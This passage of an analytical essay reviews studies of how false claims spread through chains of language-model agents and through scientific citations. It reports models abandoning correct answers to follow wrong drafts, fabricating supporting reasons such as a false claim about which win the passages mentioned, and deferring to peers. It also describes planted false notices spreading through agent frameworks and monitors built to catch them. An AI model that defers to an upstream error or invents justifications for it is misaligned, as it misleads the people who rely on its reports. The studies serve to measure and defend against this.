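A more basic problem is that multiplying the rates works only if the second and third are measured on errors that the earlier checks missed. They appear to be measured on all 346. The first check caught 261 errors and the three together caught 266, so the last two caught only 5 of the 85 that the first had missed. An error that escaped the first check therefore had about a 94 percent chance of escaping the other two, not the 43 percent that the formula implies. The same program did all three checks, so it would tend to miss the same errors each time.

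In total, the checks missed 80 errors, or 23.1 percent. Some presumably disappeared as the Writer shortened the text. If they survived at the rate seen without checks, about 49 would have reached the final report, which is fairly close to the 56 that did.

The checks also lowered the reports' quality scores from a separate evaluator that looked only at internal consistency. They averaged 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.16 for reports without checks and 4.44 for those checked only at the end. A false figure with a fitting explanation reads better than a gap, so a reviewer who rewards consistency may prefer it.

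### A falling error score

Jamshidi and colleagues instead asked models about ten well-known topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, in 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three. Every agent could see the original question and all the earlier answers. The main runs had no planted errors, so the agents were revising mistakes that other models had made on their own.

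The hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 across three agents. Because the score is averaged over a response's claims, it can fall even when the number of false claims rises.

The fall also coincides with a change of model. Llama 3's average score across all its responses matches the third agent's score to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average exactly matches the average for first agents. GPT-5.3 therefore seems always to have gone first in the main runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and then Llama 3. If Llama 3's claims tend to score lower, the score would fall even if no agent corrected anything.

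Runs with the models in different orders help separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 when it went last. This 0.09 improvement is a little over half the 0.15 fall in the main runs. Revising earlier answers therefore seems to lower the score, but a good part of the headline result may come from the choice of the last model.

The score also depends partly on how closely each claim resembles a list of verified facts about the topic, so deleting a true detail that isn't on the list can improve the score. This may be one reason factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score improved. Jamshidi and colleagues suggest that later agents sometimes left out valid details or replaced them with safer, less informative statements.

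A single model with access to retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score (0.352) than the three-agent chain, but it had the highest accuracy of the methods compared, at 0.815. A single model without documents scored 0.792 on accuracy. Access to sources seems to have improved factual accuracy more than revision by other models did.

### What the table of corrections leaves out

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next.

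| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Preserved as a hallucination | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Corrections are nearly five times as common as amplifications, which is evidence against the idea that later models usually make errors worse. But the table has no row for true claims that stayed true, so the 35.2 percent isn't a share of everything the agents wrote. And "corrected" means that a claim's score improved, which isn't quite the same as a person checking that the new claim is true.

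The table also leaves out newly invented claims, since it follows only claims from the earlier text. If the second agent corrected the Eastmere ferry's 40,000 passengers to 24,000 but attributed the lower figure to a made-up cut in Sunday sailings, the table would record only the correction, though the made-up cut would still affect the second response's average score.

Jamshidi and colleagues list runs with planted errors in their experimental design, along with chains of five and seven agents, but they report no separate results for either. Results for the planted-error runs would have allowed a more direct comparison with Singh and Pawar.

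### When the source is in view

The two studies may differ because later agents lacked the source in one and knew the subject in the other. If so, giving an agent the source should protect it from a false claim. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of models. The first model drafted an answer, and the second, the receiver, gave its own answer with or without the draft and with or without the source material. The 750 tasks came from five collections and were database queries and questions about written passages. The errors in the drafts were the first model's own.

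On four of the collections, GPT-4o mini followed wrong drafts in 61 to 95 percent of cases, even though it had the source. It also got most of these questions wrong without the draft. Since GPT-4o mini had written the drafts too, both calls would naturally fail on many of the same questions. In 6 to 23 percent of cases, however, it followed a wrong draft on a question it could answer correctly without one.

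A fairer test of the draft's influence uses only questions that the receiver could answer alone. The questions here come from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several passages. After reading wrong drafts, GPT-4o mini answered 17 of 64 questions incorrectly, compared with one of 64 without the drafts. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 10 of 64 incorrectly after reading wrong drafts, and Kimi K2.6 answered 3 of 70 incorrectly.

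Across all five receivers and all the collections, drafts overturned 297 of the 2,667 answers (11 percent) that the receivers could get right alone. That figure includes questions with correct drafts, so the rate for wrong drafts must be higher. Kimi resisted errors on HotpotQA but lost 32 percent of its correct answers on database queries, the highest rate in the study. Newer models may do better, but a model that resists errors in one kind of task won't necessarily resist them in another.

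The overall accuracy figures for GPT-4o mini show how little the source added once the model had a draft.

| Collection | Neither draft nor source | Source only | Draft only | Draft and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.1% | 72.9% | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| LBMusique (combining passages) | 14.6% | 46.2% | 52.5% | 53.9% |
| L2W (combining passages) | 25.7% | 52.4% | 72.3% | 74.1% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 14.2% | 63.6% | 86.0% | 86.8% |
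| BIRD (database queries) | 4.7% | 38.7% | 31.3% | 40.0% |

The source improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy by more than 26 points in every collection when the model had no draft, but by less than 2 points in four of the five when it had one. The model seems to have relied mainly on the draft. This often helped because many of the drafts were right, but on HotpotQA the model would have done better with the source alone.

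The receivers also responded to what the draft concluded. Gong and colleagues took 100 HotpotQA questions with correct drafts and rewrote each draft to argue for a wrong answer, leaving the source passages unchanged. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 96 to 57 percent, below the 91 percent it reached without a draft. In 77 of the 82 cases they examined where a receiver had changed a correct answer, the new answer matched the specific mistake in the draft.

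Several obvious remedies did little. Calling the draft the work of an "unverified tool" instead of a teammate made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the receiver that the evidence took precedence. Letting the receiver answer first didn't restore its use of the evidence when the draft was wrong. A warning that named the exact conflict between the draft and the source worked best. The conflict was already known in the experiment, but a real pipeline would have to find it before giving such a warning.

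Becker and colleagues had more success with a general warning in debates. One sentence about unreliable information recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when agents voted. Many of their questions needed only common sense or moral judgement, so an agent that distrusted the false passage could rely on what it already knew.

### Defending a wrong draft

Some receivers repeated the wrong answer and added arguments for it. One question was when the football club Birmingham City had last beaten Aston Villa. The passages listed a league win in March 2005 and a cup win in December 2010. DeepSeek gave the later date when it worked alone. After reading a draft that gave 2005, it quoted the league result, left out the cup result and added the false claim that 2005 was the most recent win mentioned in the passages.

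In another case, Kimi justified the answer "Canary Islands" by calling them the "primary archipelagic grouping" in the passages. Gong and colleagues say Kimi invented this idea. The example is weaker than it looks, because the question was which larger area has Tenerife as its most populated island, and according to the passages, this is true of both the Canary Islands and Macaronesia, the expected answer.

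Two annotators read 60 of these explanations from DeepSeek and Kimi and agreed that nearly all of them cited relevant evidence but still followed the wrong draft. The annotators couldn't reliably distinguish cases where the model rationalised the answer from cases where it detected the conflict but adopted the draft's answer, so the study has no count of invented justifications.

### What a later model needs to correct an error

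The suggested reconciliation is partly right. A model that doesn't know the answer and can't see the source is unlikely to correct an arbitrary figure except by luck. Most of Zeng's chains, for example, passed on the wrong name for the person in charge of a task, and nothing in the brief could have revealed the mistake. But Gong and colleagues' results show that having the right information isn't enough for a model to correct an error.

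Whether a pipeline corrects errors also depends on the ability of its models. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) passed multiple-choice questions along chains of three models, each of which could see the question and the answer so far. On 127 programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone got 99 percent right, GPT-4o 69 percent and a Claude Sonnet model 54 percent. With the order GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, the final answers were 99 percent correct, so Gemini corrected nearly all the mistakes that reached it. Reversing the order lowered accuracy to 72 percent, because the weaker models replaced many of Gemini's correct answers.

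Weaker models don't always do this kind of harm. GPT-4o alone got 44 percent of a set of exam questions right, but a chain with it last, after Gemini and Claude, got 87 percent. GPT-4o must have kept most of the correct answers it received, so its tendency to accept earlier answers, which also lets errors through, was useful here.

The form of the handoff can also greatly affect accuracy. When Barrak gave each agent a defined role and passed the answers on in a consistent format, the accuracy of the chain that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o rose from 72 to 99 percent on the programming problems. On a set of logic questions, the same change raised accuracy by only 2 points.

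Doubting an answer is different from correcting it. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, make this distinction for models that debate answers or review their own. They count an error as detected if the model changes the answer, although a change can also happen by chance. The chance that a response contains a successful correction is then:

P(correction) = P(change) × P(right after the change)

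In debates about competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 changed its answer in 21 percent of cases, and 16 percent of the new answers were right, so it successfully corrected only about 3 percent of its responses. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer in 1.7 percent of cases, and 47 percent of the new answers were right, so it successfully corrected less than 1 percent. Across all the experiments, 53 to 94 percent of the changed answers were wrong.

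Those models worked without extended reasoning, and current models would solve many more of the problems. But the calculation also applies to harder questions. Encouraging a model to challenge what it receives only raises the chance that it rejects an error. If it is unlikely to then find the right answer, it will mostly replace the error with a different one.

A reviewer that rejects answers too readily can also damage correct work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewed answers and sent some back for revision. When a model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 35 percent of the correct ones, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Whenever the model that wrote a correct answer followed a mistaken criticism of it, the revised answer was wrong, so some correct answers survived only because the model did not follow the criticism.

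Long tasks give agents more chances to notice a mistake, but they often miss them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined records of failed runs. In 90 percent of the failed runs from Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, the record contained evidence contradicting the error, but no agent used it. In another system, CaptainAgent, 39 percent of the failures began with a fabrication. Because the study included only failures, it can't show how often agents used such evidence to correct an error and complete the task.

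The fourth premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. Later models do correct errors, particularly on familiar subjects or when a more capable model comes last. The premise holds better for specific figures and names that the next model cannot check, and it sometimes holds even when the model has the source. Of these experiments, the one by Gong and colleagues comes closest to directly testing the effect of access to the source, but it covers only a single handoff. A useful next step would be to rerun Singh and Pawar's errors through the same pipeline with the filings available to every agent.

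### Counting what the chain added

Neither Singh and Pawar nor Jamshidi and colleagues counted elaborations. Cao and Dou came closer by measuring what fraction of each text was unsupported, but the truth of their original claims was unknown, and the five models in their chains were small.

An unsupported claim usually survived all five stages. In chains that used the same model throughout, 77 percent of the final texts still contained the original claim, unchanged or with something added. In the chain that mixed five models, 60 percent did.

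The share of texts that kept the claim and added to it is probably the study's best measure of elaboration, because it excludes texts that contradicted the claim. This share rose from 10.0 to 14.7 percent in the same-model chains and from 3.5 to 28.9 percent in the mixed chain. Up to about three in ten final texts therefore fit the predicted pattern, in which a claim survives and gains unsupported detail.

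The instruction may have encouraged some models to add details that made the summary sound verified. Every call asked for a "concise verified summary" but supplied no new evidence, so the models couldn't verify the claim. Cao and Dou didn't test a different wording.

Much of the unsupported detail also appeared before any model had received another model's text. In the same-model chains, the unsupported fraction was 0.207 after the first call, two thirds of its final value of 0.311. Each later call added less than the one before, with increases of 0.051, 0.027, 0.016 and 0.010.

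In the mixed chain, by contrast, the fraction was 0.148 after the third model, Llama 3.1, then rose to 0.466 after Mistral 7B and 0.590 after Granite 3.3. Because the models always ran in the same order, these results don't establish whether Mistral adds more detail than the others or whether any model would have added as much to the same text.

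## How agreement among models is mistaken for evidence

A false claim can look better supported when several models repeat it, even if none of them adds anything to it. In the ferry example, the council briefing and the tourist board both give 40,000 passengers for 2023, but the models that wrote their text took the figure from the same newsletter. The argument's fifth premise is that models and readers count endorsements like these as independent.

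Suppose a reader who has seen none of these documents gives the figure a 10 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a document is four times as likely to give the figure if it is right as if it is wrong. Each independent document that gives the figure then multiplies the odds by 4, so three of them raise the odds to 64 to 9, a probability of 88 percent. If all three copied the figure from one source, they multiply the odds by 4 only once, which raises them to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. A reader who doesn't notice the copying will think the figure is probably right when it is still probably wrong.

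### Reports that are neither copies nor independent

Most reports with a shared origin fall between copies and independent evidence. Shao and colleagues built test cases in which the right conclusion can be calculated exactly. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, and each source issues three reports, each of which is right 65 percent of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated. The last column of the table applies their weights to a reader who starts at 50 percent and sees three agreeing reports from one source.

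| Correlation between one source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these cases to four models and told them how reliable and how correlated the reports were. They also tested a common remedy, an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. In the 744 cases with uncorrelated errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly every time. Because the later reports contained real information, ignoring them left the models' probabilities off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). Without the instruction, their answers had been almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the errors were uncorrelated,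 but better when the reports were copies.

Strong models can therefore discount dependent reports correctly if told how dependent the reports are, but in most chains nobody tells them. A blanket rule to count each source once would correct the mistake about the newsletter, but it would also discard evidence from reporters who had each checked something themselves.

### Why models agree on the same mistakes

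Models can make the same mistake even if they have read different documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This measure excludes shared correct answers, so two models don't count as alike just because both are accurate. The rate was higher among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher among more accurate models, which suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike.

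Some questions have one especially plausible wrong answer, and the paper acknowledges that better models may choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Shared errors therefore don't prove that the models learned them from the same source. But if most models give the same wrong answer, for whatever reason, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is correct.

A model also seems to accept an error more readily if it might have made the same one. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis tested this on 12 models in more than ten million trials. In one of their examples, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. A model that already gives 137 some probability is more likely to accept this result than one that would never have produced that number. So models will probably accept an error most readily when it is typical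 of their own family, and developers are most likely to put models from the same family in a chain.

Asking a model to check an answer may help less than one would hope. In some of Kawada and Kellis's logic problems, models judged a proposed answer wrong when asked to check it, but used the same answer in 93 to 100 percent of cases when asked to solve the problem. But a series of messages shifted the models' answers by less than the sum of the messages' separate effects, so models don't treat every repetition as completely new evidence.

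### When debate corrects an error and when it spreads one

In 2023, Du and colleagues made an early case for debate between language models as a way to improve factuality and reasoning. Debate is appealing partly because agents that make different mistakes can correct one another, and even a simple vote has this advantage. If three agents are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 percent when they always make the same errors. If each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, a vote among independent agents lowers accuracy to 35 percent.

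A debate can do better than a vote because one agent with a good argument can persuade the others, but a bad argument can persuade them too. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found this. Wynn and colleagues reported that agents often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one under the influence of their peers, and Pitre and colleagues found that agents gave up correct reasoning to match the group.

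For a debate to correct an error, at least one agent needs the relevant information, and the others have to give it more weight than their own agreement. Anthropic tested this with what psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted for one. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were scattered among individual agents.

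Suppose four agents have to decide whether the Eastmere ferry's traffic rose or fell in 2023. All four have read the newsletter. One has also seen the accounts, and another knows that the boat spent the spring under repair. All four will start out thinking traffic rose, and they will reach the right answer only if those two share what the others haven't heard.

Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85 percent of 400 runs, while groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent. Four agents voting at random would give the better option a majority 31 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could reason about the evidence but failed to pool it. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the others agree.

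The structure of a pipeline can cause a similar loss without any discussion among the models. Mazumder and colleagues placed identifying strings in early messages and checked how far they travelled. Depending on the model, an agent that had to merge several branches of work lost a string at 1.6 to 5 times the rate of an agent in a simple chain. In many of these cases, only one branch contained the string. A merging agent could likewise lose a correction that comes from one branch and keep a false claim that comes from three.

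Telling agents to distrust one another wouldn't solve this problem. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on four scripted scouts to learn, for example, which of two routes was faster. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the lies. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. An agent that ignored any scout who disagreed with the others would do well on this test, but on the hidden-profile test it would ignore the one colleague who had seen the accounts.

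According to Anthropic, all the models it tested understand in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but they don't act on this unless prompted. Shao and colleagues' results fit that view, since their best models handled dependence very well when the prompt described it. The fifth premise therefore seems to accurately describe what many models do by default, but not the limits of what they can do.

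### Answering in turn or separately

Agents can copy each other's answers only if they can see them. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of arranging four agents with fixed roles, such as regulator or risk manager, on 5,760 invented credit applications. In one arrangement, the agents decided in turn, and each saw the earlier decisions. In the other, they decided separately, and another model made the final decision.

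When large models decided in turn, they agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors. Small models agreed about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors. Near-total agreement doesn't prove that the later agents were deferring, because copies of one model would often agree on an application anyway. The effect of the order is better evidence of deference, since approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did, although the agents and applications were the same. The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of this effect, but even with a 70-billion-parameter model the approval rate varied by at least 14 percentage points.

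Having the models decide separately removed the effect of order, but the result still depended on which model combined their decisions. A small Llama model in this role approved about 98 percent of applications, including 95 percent of those from people with low credit scores. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may well defer less, but the hidden-profile results, which come from newer models, suggest that the problem persists.

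### How an outdated notice spread through six frameworks

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim among agents much as epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease. They say a group has reached false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds. Because stating a claim and relying on it both count as adoption, their measure doesn't distinguish an agent that only uses the claim from one that invents new reasons to believe it.

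Their mathematical model gives each agent i a probability sᵢ of having adopted the claim. From one round to the next, this changes according to the rule

new sᵢ = (1 − δ) sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ)]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and drop it with probability δ. The second covers agents that don't hold it yet, and β is the probability that one message from an adopter convinces a reader. If β is 0.4 and an agent reads messages from three adopters, its probability of adopting the claim in that round is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent.

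The rule gives each of the three messages a separate chance to convince the reader, even if all three adopters got the claim from the same newsletter. The rule therefore assumes the behaviour that the fifth premise describes.

When few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts that the claim will spread if β times the network's spectral radius exceeds δ. The spectral radius, calculated from which agents read which others, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ in groups of five agents over five rounds. The spectral radii below follow from the connections they describe.

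| Network | Spectral radius | β | δ | β × radius | Final share of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Four agents exchange messages with a hub | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The condition fails in the one-way chain. Since 0 isn't greater than 0.005, the claim shouldn't spread, yet it reached 92 percent of the agents. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this result. A simple explanation is that the condition tests whether a claim can keep growing by going round in loops, and a one-way chain has no loops. A claim can still pass through every agent once. If each handoff succeeds 92 percent of the time, the claim has a 72 percent chance of getting through all four at the first attempt. A developer who relied on the condition could conclude that a one-way pipeline is safe when nearly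 every agent in it would pass on the error.

The "claim" in these runs was also only a random codeword, and an agent counted as an adopter if it repeated the codeword exactly, so the estimates describe copying rather than belief. The model's predictions were typically off by 3 to 7 percentage points for the codeword, and by about 17 when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with false messages.

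Their best-known result comes from a separate experiment on six popular software frameworks for organising agents into teams. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and tracked it through teams of three or four agents. In five frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, 89 percent did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

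These figures are less alarming than they look, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's instructions. Developers train models to follow such instructions, and an agent normally has no reason to doubt the information they contain about its data. When the researchers instead sent a false claim to an agent as a plainly worded message, it reached the final output in at most 12 percent of runs in all but one combination of framework and task, where the rate was 47 percent. Claims framed more persuasively reached it far more often.

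Mazumder and colleagues also found much less spread. They added a false statement to one agent's context and counted how many later responses endorsed it or relied on it. The share ranged from 18 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test, more plausible falsehoods spread further. These are percentages of responses, while Xie and colleagues counted agents at the end of a run, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they do suggest that agents don't normally all adopt a false claim. Both studies measured adoption and didn't count new reasons.

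How far a false claim spreads depends on where in the network it starts. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a falsehood planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10 to 16 percent of them. A coordinator's message goes to everyone, so several workers can repeat it, and someone who reads only their reports could mistake the repeated claim for several separate findings.

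Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. Their evidence is that the agents had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work if someone intervened at step two, 2.9 at step four and 3.9 at step six. But a later intervention will nearly always come after more contaminated work. To show that correction becomes harder, they would have to measure how often it succeeds at each step.

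*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses a measure from epidemiology, the reproduction number, to track false claims. A value above 1 means that they keep spreading. Six different agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without safeguards, the reproduction number was 1.08, only just above that threshold. External checks, adjustable trust in each agent and the isolation of unreliable agents together lowered it to 0.81. A separate amplification factor fell from 1.34 to 1.08, so by that measure errors may still have grown slightly.

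### A safeguard that tracks each claim

Xie and colleagues' own safeguard is a program that sits between the agents and records where claims come from. It splits every message into single claims and compares each one with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from them, the program lets it through. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. Any other claim is treated as uncertain. The fastest setting passes uncertain claims on with a warning label. The balanced setting checks those from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers, against outside evidence, and the strict setting checks all of them.

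This design should work well against false corroboration. If the council briefing and the tourist board both repeated the newsletter's 40,000, the program would still treat the figure as unconfirmed, because an agent's endorsement doesn't count as confirmation. The design's weak point is the confirmed list. If a false claim gets onto that list, the program will let through everything that follows from the claim.

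On average, the fastest setting kept the planted claims out of 89 percent of final outputs, and the strict setting kept them out of 94 percent. When agents reviewed their own messages instead, the claims stayed out of 32 percent. Some of the difference may come from the knowledge base the researchers built for the checks, and a real system won't always have one that covers the claims it needs to check. The safeguard also worked less well in LangGraph, one of the frameworks with a central coordinator. For one type of planted message, even the strict setting let the claim into 23 percent of final outputs.

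The strict setting used about 58,000 tokens (pieces of text) for each usable output without the planted claim and took 218 seconds, compared with 13,000 tokens and 92 seconds for self-review. The fastest setting provided most of the benefit while using 21,000 tokens and taking 150 seconds.

Blocking claims was essential, because a warning does little if the next agent still receives the claim and carries on as before. When the researchers kept the checks but turned off the program's ability to hold back or return claims, only 3 percent of final outputs were free of the planted claim, about the same as with no safeguard. This version also used more tokens than any other in that comparison.

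### Rumours assembled from true posts

In the experiments above, someone had to supply the false claim, but agents can also reach a false conclusion together from true statements alone. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours about six news events. They gave agents accurate social-media posts that suggested a rumour without establishing it. Each agent wrote its own account of the posts before seeing the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it.

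Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65 percent of the time. For instance, posts about the siege of a café in Sydney mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. Agents concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts did not establish that all 13 were hostages. Other posts reported that a police officer was present early in the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later that he had died. An agent concluded that he was the first victim.

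Agents in this study adopted a claim and also supplied the missing link themselves, so it is closer to a study of invention than the work on frameworks is. But the main figure is still the rate at which agents accepted the claims, and Hu and colleagues didn't count the links the agents invented. Some agents may already have believed a rumour, since the events were real and well known. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting one wasn't always a factual mistake, although the posts still didn't justify it.

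The researchers then took a majority vote among five runs of each model. Across groups of models, the majority accepted 60 to 75 percent of the rumours, about the same as single agents did. Voting couldn't be expected to help, because each agent was more likely to be wrong than right. If five agents had each independently accepted a rumour 70 percent of the time, the majority would have accepted it 84 percent of the time. The actual rates were lower, probably because the five runs tended to accept or reject the same rumours, as one would expect of copies that read the same posts.

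The votes came from one model that had drawn the same unsupported conclusion several times from one set of posts. A reader who saw only the votes might think that five analysts had confirmed the number of hostages.

A separate judge did little better, accepting 58 to 70 percent of the rumours even though it could read the original posts as well as all five agents' accounts. The judge was a small DeepSeek model, and a stronger one might have noticed more of the gaps. The five agents' confident explanations may also have made the missing link look established.

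Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor that checked whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the rumour. If none would and the posts strongly promoted the rumour, the monitor warned the agent. The agents' decisions became 6 to 29 percentage points more accurate. Some of that gain may have come from a new option to answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as correct for a rumour.

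Such a monitor would also raise doubts about many true claims. When the researchers assembled posts around true claims in the same way, the monitor found direct support in only 39 percent of the collections. Some true conclusions require combining several posts, as when two altitude readings show that a plane was descending fast. The monitor checks each post separately, so it can't distinguish such a conclusion from a guess that five agents share.

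## How citations and search results give invented claims a record

When a claim from a chain of models appears on a public page, it gains an author, a date and a web address. Other writers can cite the page, and search tools can pass it to other models. A reader usually can't tell whether the author measured something, copied the claim or let a model write it.

Scholars passed claims from one work to the next in this way long before language models existed. Because scholars list their sources, researchers can trace a single claim through hundreds of papers and count how each one treated it.

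### How a claim about a muscle disease became established

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim and found 675 citations among them that concerned it.

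Four papers with experimental data supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

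The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Nobody published an argument against the critical papers, though authors might have found them less convincing. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones. One of those two never appeared in the laboratory's citations again, although the laboratory cited other experimental papers on β-amyloid 104 times.

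Much of the apparent support came from papers with no data on the question, such as reviews. Greenberg calls this amplification, and he measured it by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that link one paper to another. If a paper cites four experiments directly, it adds four paths. If it instead cites three reviews that each cite those four experiments, it adds 15 paths, three to the reviews and 12 through them to the experiments, though the evidence is still the same four experiments.

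Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold to 636, while the number of supportive paths rose 777-fold to 220,553, an increase from about 3 paths per citation to about 347. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 percent of all the paths. Paths would multiply in any growing literature, including one about a true claim, so a large number of them doesn't show that a claim is wrong or that much evidence supports it.

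Greenberg uses "invention" for several ways that citations create facts. For example, some papers stated that β-amyloid builds up before other damage appears in the muscle. One experimental paper suggested only that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it but stated flatly that they come first, which is hedge loss spread over two papers. Some version of this claim appeared in 27 papers, which backed it with 37 citations, 9 of them to papers that didn't discuss the order of events.

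Three other papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, although it had found no β-amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few fibres containing it in the other two. Over the next ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Greenberg also ranked the papers with an algorithm of the kind search engines use, which identifies authorities from the pattern of links alone. The top ten papers all supported the claim. He then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited comparable critical evidence available at the time, and five of the six critical papers became authorities. This result is nearly automatic, since the ranking depends on citations and he had added citations to the critical papers. It is still a reason for caution about search tools that rank pages by their links, because those rankings partly reflect what authors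 chose to leave out.

None of this settles whether β-amyloid injures muscle, and Greenberg did no experiments to test it. He also accepts that authors often repeat claims that rest on sound data. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern among 51 follow-up studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. A paper questioning the operation received only two citations. The reviewers wrote of "believers" and a "feeding frenzy", so they were hardly neutral, but their tone doesn't affect the citation counts.

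### The 1980 letter about addiction

Citations can also distort a single source that hundreds of authors mention. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had found only four well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic drug. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of it. The letter didn't give doses or lengths of treatment.

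In 2017, Leung and colleagues reported in the same journal that they had found 608 citations of the letter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72 percent of them used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81 percent didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. Leaving out the hospital matters more than repeating the word "rare", which Porter and Jick had used themselves, because someone who gets a few doses on a ward is in a very different position from someone who takes the same drug at home for years.

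Some authors also added details that were not in the letter. A 1998 paper claimed that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". A 1994 paper treated the letter as if it were about cancer patients, and a 2014 paper called it a "study" and described the four cases as psychological dependency.

Even someone writing about the error can easily repeat it. In an article on Leung and colleagues' findings, the online magazine Inverse reprinted the letter and then summarised it as a claim about patients with chronic pain, although the letter doesn't contain the word "pain". Having the original in view didn't prevent the mistake, just as it didn't in the experiments that gave a model both a draft and its source.

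Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. Citations more than doubled in 1996, around the time the opioid OxyContin went on sale, so interest in the new drug may have increased the citations as much as the citations increased interest in the drug. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter alone profoundly affected medical care, and regard it as typical of how drug companies and others exerted influence. The journal has since added a note to the letter warning that authors had cited it "heavily and uncritically".

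### Measuring distortion across millions of citations

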